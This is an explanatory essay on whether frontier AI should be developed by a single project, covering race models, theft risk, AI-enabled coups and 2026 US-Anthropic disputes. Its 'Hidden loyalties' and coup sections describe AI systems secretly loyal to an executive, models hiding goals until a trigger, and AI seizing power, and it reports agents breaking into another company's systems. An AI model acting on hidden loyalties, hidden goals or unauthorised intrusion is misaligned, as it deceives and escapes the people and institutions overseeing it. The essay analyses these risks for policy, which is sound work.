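| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the risk in every row. More knowledge increases it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The one exception is that adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

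These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down and bring no commercial benefit, although real customers may pay for reliability. Each team chooses its level of safety once, with an accurate idea of the risk. The most important assumption for the single-project debate is that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety (s = 1), and the risk would be zero. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about a real monopoly, which might misjudge the danger or hurry for political reasons.

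*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human players for the racing mechanism. Unsafe development became more attractive to participants who were behind, since it offered a chance to catch up. Unsafe choices persisted even when participants faced a substantial risk themselves. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices after controlling for their position and the history of play. This supports the premise that competition itself causes some of the risk-taking, though a game like this leaves out the engineers, customers and regulators who might restrain a company.

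A stronger objection to the 2013 model is that real companies can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

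If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, only restraint is an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. According to the paper, the two firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together when the risk is above (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. If g is one half and profits would grow by 10% a year, the risk must exceed 5% a year. Restraint may need a higher risk than that to last, since either firm might still gain by speeding up alone.

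Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the 2013 model about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams learn only how close the race is, and they move only once. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a closer fit for companies that release several AI systems a year, so transparency probably helps more than it harms.

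Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much faster AI laboratories advance when they race than when a common rule limits the compute each may use for research. He modelled the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months. The common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

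These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition to make the model reproduce the assumed speed. The comparisons between policies are more informative than the figures themselves. In the model, each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, as long as their number does not change the industry's total risk at a given level of research. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

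Gan's results also weaken the argument that racing justifies a merger. In his model, the common rule brings the whole benefit while leaving the three companies separate. Complete openness would in theory do the same, because if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. The premise that companies have incentives to race is well supported, but it favours a single project only if a binding rule is unachievable.

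### More actors, more chances of a reckless act

Some things happen if even one person decides to do them. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. Four may keep their weights secret, but if the fifth publishes its own, the others' restraint achieves little. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem arises even among people who all want the best for everyone.

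In their model, each actor estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. An actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n actors refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

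1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, the chance is 5% for one actor, 14% for three and about 40% for ten (1 − 0.95^10). It rises even though each actor is as careful as before, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic member of the group.

One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy kept nuclear policy out of public debate, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

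The 40% figure assumes that the companies err independently, which is doubtful. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar tests, so if one overlooks a danger, the others may too. If all ten always judged alike, the chance of a mistake would stay at 5%.

A case in between is more realistic. Suppose nine out of ten harmful actions are so obviously harmful that nobody misjudges them, while the tenth is so deceptive that each actor has a 50% chance of misjudging it. Each actor's average error rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten actors commits a reckless act is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^10), or about 10%. Shared blind spots therefore remove most of the extra risk from having many actors, and so most of the benefit of a merger.

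A merger could also change p. One project does better than ten independent developers only if its error rate is below 40%, which is easy to achieve. In the example with shared blind spots, the rate must be below 10%, which is harder for an organisation that has lost its outside critics. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, considered a rule that the tallest member of a group decides for everyone. The rule removes the bias towards action but doesn't protect against the tallest member's own errors. Having several developers also helps when an action is good, since one of them will probably take it even if others are too cautious. A single project might wrongly keep a useful safety technique to itself.

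Actors can correct for the unilateralist's curse without merging. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when four actors could each go ahead, each should do so only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accordingly argues that the curse is not a flaw of all collective action. This reply works better for disinterested scientists than for companies. A developer that expects to profit from a release has a reason to accept a lower estimated benefit than the common good requires, so the 2016 model may understate the problem in a commercial industry.

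*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, acting without general consent has often turned out well. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform. But this record consists mostly of mistakes that people could survive and correct, so it is weaker evidence about releasing a capability that nobody can take back.

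### Leaks, thefts and copies

A company can act responsibly and still be the source of a dangerous capability if someone steals its model weights or an employee takes its methods elsewhere. A thief needs to succeed against only one project. If each of three projects has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

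Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this premise in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) in terms of attack surface, the points where an attacker might get in. The note considers what would happen if the United States merged its AGI developers or closed all but the leading one. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could spend more on protection than any one of several companies, and it would probably have access to the government's best security.

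Forethought then gives several reasons why the gain might be small:

- A single project would be a more valuable target, so attacks could be more serious and start earlier, before its defences were ready.
- The government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.
- Some attack surface grows with the total number of people and buildings, so a single project much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to enter.

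Forethought concludes that stealing from one project would be harder but more tempting, and that the net effect on security is unclear. It argues that stronger defences would shut out many criminals and small states, which would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. But China has far more resources than these groups, and centralisation might make it try harder, so the project could be less successful at keeping China out.

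Readers who replied to the note thought it too optimistic about protecting several projects, because a group is only as secure as its weakest member. That is true when any stolen model would be equally dangerous. But the company with the weakest security may also have the weakest model, and a government could concentrate its help on the two or three developers at the frontier. A licence that required strict security for frontier training would address much of this concern. Companies that failed to qualify would have to stop that training, which would leave fewer projects but not necessarily only one.

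### Forethought's verdict on a single Western project

Forethought considers racing within the West separately from racing with China. Centralising would end races between Western companies, but teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without centralisation. Companies also have reasons to compete on safety, which Forethought calls "races to the top". They examine one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want safe products. Forethought is unsure whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners, and expects the net benefit of centralising to be modest.

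Competition with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can afford to stop and test, so speeding up now could paradoxically allow more caution later. Pooling all Western compute would seem to increase the lead. Forethought lists several effects that could cancel this out:

- China might centralise too, and do it more efficiently.
- Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project.
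- China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.
- A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

The first effect looks weaker than it did in 2024, because China is so short of chips that it would struggle to match an American project quickly. Forethought named this possibility as one way its analysis could be wrong. But if China could not build faster, it would have more reason to steal.

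Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good. Its deciding reason is that a single project would concentrate power, and a small group could use it to seize control of the state. Forethought also expects centralising to bring little benefit, because it thinks the government could regulate several companies and secure them well enough. It stresses that it is uncertain, and says that no one should be very confident in centralisation.

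The note says Forethought would change its mind if it proved impossible to secure several projects or to regulate races between them, if someone designed a single project with reliable checks on its leaders, or if the risk of losing control of AI were larger than it believes. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and differing estimates of this chance probably explain much of the disagreement. A reader who put it at 50%, and expected one careful project to halve it, could accept a considerable risk of tyranny in exchange. Halving a 5% chance would reduce it by only 2.5 percentage points, which would justify a much smaller risk of tyranny.

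Some readers who replied to the note saw the costs of centralising as benefits. Forethought treats bureaucracy as a threat to the American lead, but one reader called a slower pace the most important argument for centralising. This reader compared AI with research on nuclear fusion, where a few large projects replaced many small ones and progress slowed. Another reader answered that fusion may have centralised because it was hard. The fusion example also supports Forethought's worry about lost ideas because, by the first reader's account, funding for one large design crowded out alternatives that might have worked better.

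Training becomes more expensive with every generation of models, but Forethought is not convinced that this makes centralisation inevitable. For instance, if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get involved through contracts instead of ownership. If one developer pulled far ahead by using AI to improve its own AI, a rule could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model.

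*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) questions whether one developer could hold so much power. Even a leading laboratory depends on investors, cloud companies and chip makers, and it needs other businesses to turn its models into useful products. These partners can influence what it builds and releases. Serving paying customers also uses chips that the laboratory might have used for research, which slows its progress.

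On that view, a merger would solve a smaller problem than its supporters think and might remove some of the outside influence that already limits the leader. However, the economic constraint may be weak. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their compute to serve users. The 2025 essay also concedes that its argument increasingly fails once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. A single project's power would be most dangerous in that period.

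Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025) suggests that general intelligence might emerge from many cooperating AI agents, none of which has it alone. If those agents had different owners, merging the largest laboratories would leave out much of the system. But large groups of agents can also form within one company, as they did at OpenAI, whose agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. A national project could run just as many agents.

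### Who wants a national project

Calls for a national AGI project usually refer to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that private companies could not keep the technology safe from China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "like" the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The commission wanted the government to fund leading companies through long contracts, which could have left several developers in place. Both proposals were mainly about beating China, and less about slowing a race within the US.

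In March 2026 the discussion site SoylentNews quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project. He proposed no plan, said nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path, and favoured a close partnership between companies and government. A week earlier the US Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The law lets the president oblige companies to accept government contracts for critical goods. Such an order would give the state power over a developer without merging it with another organisation.

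In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because he does not trust a handful of very rich men with such a dangerous technology. His argument rests partly on a fear of concentrated private power, which Forethought shares, but they disagree about whether the state would be a safer owner. Nationalisation would not automatically produce a single project, since a government could own several laboratories and let them compete.

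On the other side, Adam Thierer writes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that AI is as harmless as earlier technologies.

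People with different aims support a single project, and the best-known proposals do not specify how many developers would remain. None of these proposals includes reliable checks on a project's leaders, and Forethought looked for such checks without finding any.

### Would fewer developers agree to slow down?

Agreements are harder to keep when any one member can ruin them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each party has an independent 90% chance of keeping to a slow-down, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two parties, 53% for six and 35% for ten. Fewer parties can also watch each other more easily and have fewer interests to reconcile.

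Events in September 2026 were a rough test of this premise. More than 1,300 AI researchers and laboratory staff had signed an open letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published an essay in favour of slowing the growth of capabilities. According to Townhall, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him within days. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

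The speed of these events is evidence for the premise. A handful of executives could answer one another in public and meet in one room, which the heads of a hundred companies could not have done. But the July break-in had just frightened the whole industry, and such a shock might have produced statements of support from a larger group too. There is no similar case with more developers to test this against.

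The companies' actual agreement is weaker evidence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, including outside evaluators inside the laboratories, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could make the race less dangerous if they led to more safety work, but in his model, forcing every laboratory to use a quarter of its compute for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

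The leaders also wanted different things. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that developers should devote most of their compute to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. This could slow research as a side effect, but it is not a commitment to an agreed pace. Six companies that shared a government and had just had the same scare could not agree on a pace, so having only a few developers is not enough to ensure agreement.

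Competition law is an obstacle even when only a few companies need to agree, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Townhall mentions an industry request for an exemption. The law exists because a few large companies can coordinate well when doing so raises their profits. The same ability that would help them reach a safety agreement would also help them keep out newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the established firms.

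*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a way to prepare for a slow-down without first reducing the number of developers. The government would define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The paper also calls for faster work on verification, so that parties who distrust each other can check compliance, and warns against rules that concentrate power in a few companies.

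A slow-down among six companies would require verification, and verification would make a slow-down among twelve more feasible. A single American project would need no agreement at home, but it would still need one with China, and each side would want proof that the other had slowed down.

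## The case against: how centralised AI could concentrate power

Forethought opposed a single Western project mainly because its leaders could use it to take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, describes how that could happen. A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group, and until now every such group has needed many other people to carry out its orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do those people's work if it surpassed top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could also control robots. In April 2025 they considered such AI far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers thought it could arrive within ten years.

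### Soldiers, officials and workers

A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need soldiers to protect him, officials to pass on his orders and most other people to keep working. If enough of them refused, he would lose power. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused a public outcry that hurt Nixon badly.

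AI systems in the same jobs might not refuse. Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" for military or government AI that obeys one person or a small group. They don't expect it to arise by default. In one of their scenarios, an army under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robots that engineers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled what the robots should do when the two conflict, so in some situations they follow an illegal order.

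One safeguard is to train the systems to refuse illegal orders. But a commander could use false reports to make an illegal order look legal. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president might disagree about what the law is. A robot that refused whenever an order's legality was unclear would also be of little use in a war, so the army would press for fewer refusals. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A legislature could probably check this more easily, because counting robots is simpler than predicting their behaviour.

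A coup could succeed long before AI had replaced most soldiers. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Keeping power afterwards would take much more automation, since strikes could still paralyse a country that depended on human workers. Only a ruler with AI workers throughout the economy could ignore strikers, and he could also do without the allies who had helped him take power. An early AI-assisted coup might therefore be easier to reverse than a later one.

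### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group might not need an army of its own if its AI were much better than everyone else's. It could use the AI to design new weapons, break into the robots that the army already had, or find weaknesses in the constitution. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much AI labour such a group might command. They assume that the largest AI company in 2030 will have about 100 million H100-equivalents, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of capacity:

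10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations per second

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used its operations as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system. This range is so wide that we can conclude little more than that there could be many copies. The chip forecast is also ambitious, at about five times what the whole world had at the end of 2025.

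These systems would be most dangerous if very few people could use them. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink because the cost of staying at the frontier is growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and because the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone will bring as much progress in the first four months after full automation as in three ordinary years. If that happened, a developer with a four-month lead would be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic.

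Some of their own evidence points the other way. Since 2020 more than twenty groups have trained models that were among the most expensive of their time, compared with four groups in the previous two decades. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold a year, so smaller developers can often match the leaders a year or two later. Whether that delay matters depends almost entirely on how fast AI research speeds up once AI does it.

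Access may also narrow inside a company. In 2025 many employees had access to internal models with few safety restrictions because their work required it. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict them to fewer staff, and once AI does the research, most researchers will no longer need access. A chief executive could claim an exemption from the restrictions, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security.

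Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups, so that no one has exclusive access. Auditors, courts and legislators could then have the same AI as the president. However, each additional group with access gives spies another place to steal from, and supporters of a single project cite this risk in its favour. Letting outsiders use a model on the developer's servers, without giving them its weights, would reduce the conflict between sharing and security but not remove it.

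### Hidden loyalties

Plotters might also give AI systems a "secret loyalty". Such a system would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the likeliest culprit is the head of an AI company, who could proceed as follows:

1. He replaces most of his human researchers with AI that obeys him.
2. He orders this AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
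3. Each generation helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on.
4. The army and the government buy the resulting models, which pass their security tests.
5. When he gives the signal, they act for him.

Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. Davidson and colleagues considered the deception in such models basic and easy to discover. To be useful, a secretly loyal model would have to act flexibly in someone's interests for years, in situations nobody had foreseen. Inserting such a loyalty also took so much technical work in 2025 that coworkers would probably have noticed. The first step is therefore critical, because it removes the people who could notice.

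Keeping human reviewers in AI research would block that step but slow the research. Auditors could inspect the training data and code as well as the finished model, and security systems could record what senior executives do. But auditors would need AI roughly as good as the developer's to find anything hidden, and if a single project were far ahead, no outsider would have such AI. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues consider a single project more dangerous than several. The other is that the whole government would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect every ministry and military unit.

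Buying military robots from several companies would protect a state against a coup only if the plotters needed robots from more than one of them. Suppose that three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, and that each has an independent 5% chance of having been compromised. If a coup needs at least two of the three fleets, the chance that enough are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If one fleet is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For the state to benefit from having several suppliers, the loyal forces must therefore be able to stop a disloyal third quickly.

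The three dangers reinforce one another. A person with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties in AI systems that others could not detect. Those systems could then give him good advice and everyone else bad advice. But he would have to trust them, and Davidson and colleagues note that AI with hidden goals of its own might help a plotter seize power and then take it for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would also endanger many people outside the government he wanted to replace.

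### Why AI may favour central decisions

Power could also move to the centre gradually and legally if AI made central control more efficient. Like rulers, company headquarters have had to rely on other people, partly for their knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that most useful economic knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no planner could collect it all.

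Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reconsider that argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research volume. They model a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a franchise. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance, so the parties bargain over the income afterwards. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if the bargaining fails, so she can expect a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

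Central ownership has an advantage too, because headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain on her own. The parties divide income by the Shapley value, which gives each of them the average of what it would add if they joined one at a time in every possible order. Central ownership then gives the managers stronger incentives if

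λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

It always gives headquarters stronger incentives, so this condition is enough to make it the better arrangement. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on her own (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

Suppose, as Hayek did, that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that the café is worthless without it. Owning the second café then doesn't help headquarters bargain with the first manager, because only the second manager knows how to run that café. The benefit of coordination no longer affects their bargaining, so the managers should own the cafés however large λ is.

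AI could make the manager's knowledge transferable. It can digitise records, learn skilled workers' habits from recordings, and find patterns in sales data that no person would notice. Once headquarters can copy that knowledge, the earlier condition applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, central ownership is better when

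λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, if headquarters can handle two cafés, central ownership wins if λ is above 6.2. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may win even below these thresholds.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the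 four largest firms' share of their industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger.

These trends fit the theory but are weak evidence about advanced AI. Most began decades before it, and mergers, cheap imports and lax competition policy may explain part of them. A larger share of sales also doesn't prove that headquarters makes more of the decisions. The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases do show decisions moving to headquarters, but two famous companies may not be typical. In a more recent experiment, an AI model ran a small shop for Anthropic and failed to make a profit.

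Several conditions would still favour local decisions:

- Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how a customer's face changes during a conversation, and some situations are too rare to appear in the data.
- Distance causes delays. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must act by itself, and some military drones may have to react within milliseconds.
- Laws may restrict mergers, limit the pooling of personal data or require a human doctor or pilot.
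- People may simply want a human judge or therapist.

AI can also spread knowledge from the centre to local units. An independent café owner with a good AI system could have the purchasing and accounting skills that once required a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make decentralisation possible, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on one another.

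The model measures efficiency by the total value the parties produce. It leaves out the value of a manager's independence and the harm from abuse of central power. It therefore explains why owners might centralise, but not whether the public should want them to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political effects will depend less on centralisation itself than on whether those in charge are accountable. They warn that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively, and that firms whose AI selects people's news can influence public debate. People might also invest less in education if AI made their skills less valuable, which could weaken democracy in the longer term.

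### The One Ring

Many people would object to such power even if its holder used it well. One moral argument against a single project compares it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which could be used to dominate the world and corrupted those who used it. Its author described the comparison as deliberately one-sided, and conceded that separate projects might find it harder to agree on safety and that a single project might be inevitable, or even the best option.

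The argument has two main parts, the first of which concerns legitimacy. A project that suddenly becomes able to overrule every government and company takes away their ability to decide for themselves, however it uses that power. Everyone else then depends on its goodwill, which is bad in itself, as slavery is bad even under a kind master. By contrast, a company that grows by selling things people want has at least had to win their cooperation.

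The second part concerns corruption. Most people behave decently partly because they need others, who can criticise them or stop working with them. Someone with overwhelming power no longer faces these pressures. A centralised AI project may also attract the people who most want to control it.

The corruption argument is more useful than the legitimacy argument for comparing policies. By that argument, several projects might be safer than one because each would still need to cooperate with others, although three projects could also collude and act as one. The legitimacy argument applies to any developer that gains overwhelming power, including the winner of a race between many. An international coalition would only partly resolve the legitimacy problem, because its member governments would still need their citizens' consent.

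One possible compromise is a single project that trains the models and licenses them to many competing companies, which adapt and sell them. This would spread everyday decisions among those companies. But the project could still withdraw their licences, so they would depend heavily on it to treat them all fairly.

### The American government and its laboratories in 2026

In 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic tested how far a single AI company could resist the state. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department in July 2025, and three other developers signed similar ones. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic later asked for exceptions that would bar the department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current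 models too unreliable. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses".

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department bar its contractors from using a supplier's products. He signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

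Two courts reached different conclusions about the designations. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under the first law "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require hostile intent, and that the department's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting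 judge thought the law did require malice.

In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. Seventeen former senior national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in mid-November that government contractors using Claude would face legal risk unless Anthropic won.

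Each side could appeal to concerns about concentrated power. Anthropic's limits would have kept the state from using the company's AI for surveillance of the whole population, much as refusals have restrained rulers in the past. But the Defense Department could reply that an elected government should decide how to fight a war, and that a company able to change or withdraw a model during an operation would have too much influence over that operation. The department dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the court still found it relevant that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Davidson and colleagues have a similar worry about AI suppliers, although nobody in this case claimed to have found a hidden loyalty.

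The government was also building closer ties with the industry as a whole. In May several developers voluntarily agreed to give a government centre early access to their models, according to EY. In June Trump signed an order providing for government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land reports that the review period fell from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the final order after the industry objected. The companies evidently influenced the rules for their own supervision.

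The voluntary White House Accord of September set higher expectations for companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including supervision by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making these layers binding.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Clayton's task includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force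 to work with Clayton on protecting American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

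Such audits could uncover a hidden loyalty if the auditors looked for one and had access to the training data. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and none of the announced milestones limits what a chief executive or a president may ask a model to do. Clayton, Vance and Bessent all serve under the president, so they can oversee the companies more easily than they can oversee him.

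None of this amounts to a national project, since the laboratories remain separate companies with their own models. A government preparing for AI-enabled crime would also need some body to coordinate the work. But the events show that the executive can act against a company within days, while the courts need months to respond.

### Several companies under one government

Opponents of a single project usually want several, but separate companies may not be independent if they all answer to the same government. The government regulates them, is a major customer, and can restrict their exports, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models in June. It could give all six signatories of the accord the same instruction at once. The companies can still check for technical faults fairly independently, because one company's experts can examine another's models, but they offer much weaker protection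 against a president who wants help from all of them.

Separate private companies offer some protection, however. Anthropic refused a demand from the most powerful customer in its industry and lost that customer's business, but stayed open. Harris and Cho found that the dispute made some contractors cautious but also led to a surge in public use of Claude. In a single state project, the same people could have resigned, but they would have had no other customers and no product to keep working on.

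Dispersing AI may also transfer power to whoever has the fewest scruples. By 1 May the Defense Department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. The department could therefore do without Anthropic, although the agreements alone do not prove that all eight companies accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to sales, because one willing supplier can be enough. The former officials who supported Anthropic also fear that the ruling will discourage other developers from setting any limits.

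A refusal would have more effect if there were only one supplier, because the defence department could not buy from another. But if that supplier agreed to everything, no other company could show that a safer product was possible. If a law set the same limits for every supplier, none would gain an advantage by being unscrupulous, whether there were nine companies or one. The law would also move the decision about those limits from company lawyers and defence officials to an elected legislature.

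Courts, elections and markets might restrain even a single project, and all three had some effect in 2026. A judge ruled against the Pentagon, and customers supported a company the government had punished. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate the AI companies. Supporters of a single project can fairly say that the United States has stronger institutions than most countries that have suffered coups.

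But these institutions are slow. Anthropic waited about six months for its first full ruling, and then lost in the other court, where the majority resolved legal doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. If AI research speeds up as much as Davidson expects, a project could gain several years' worth of capability in six months. Market pressure would also be weak, because a state project could be funded by taxes and have no competitors.

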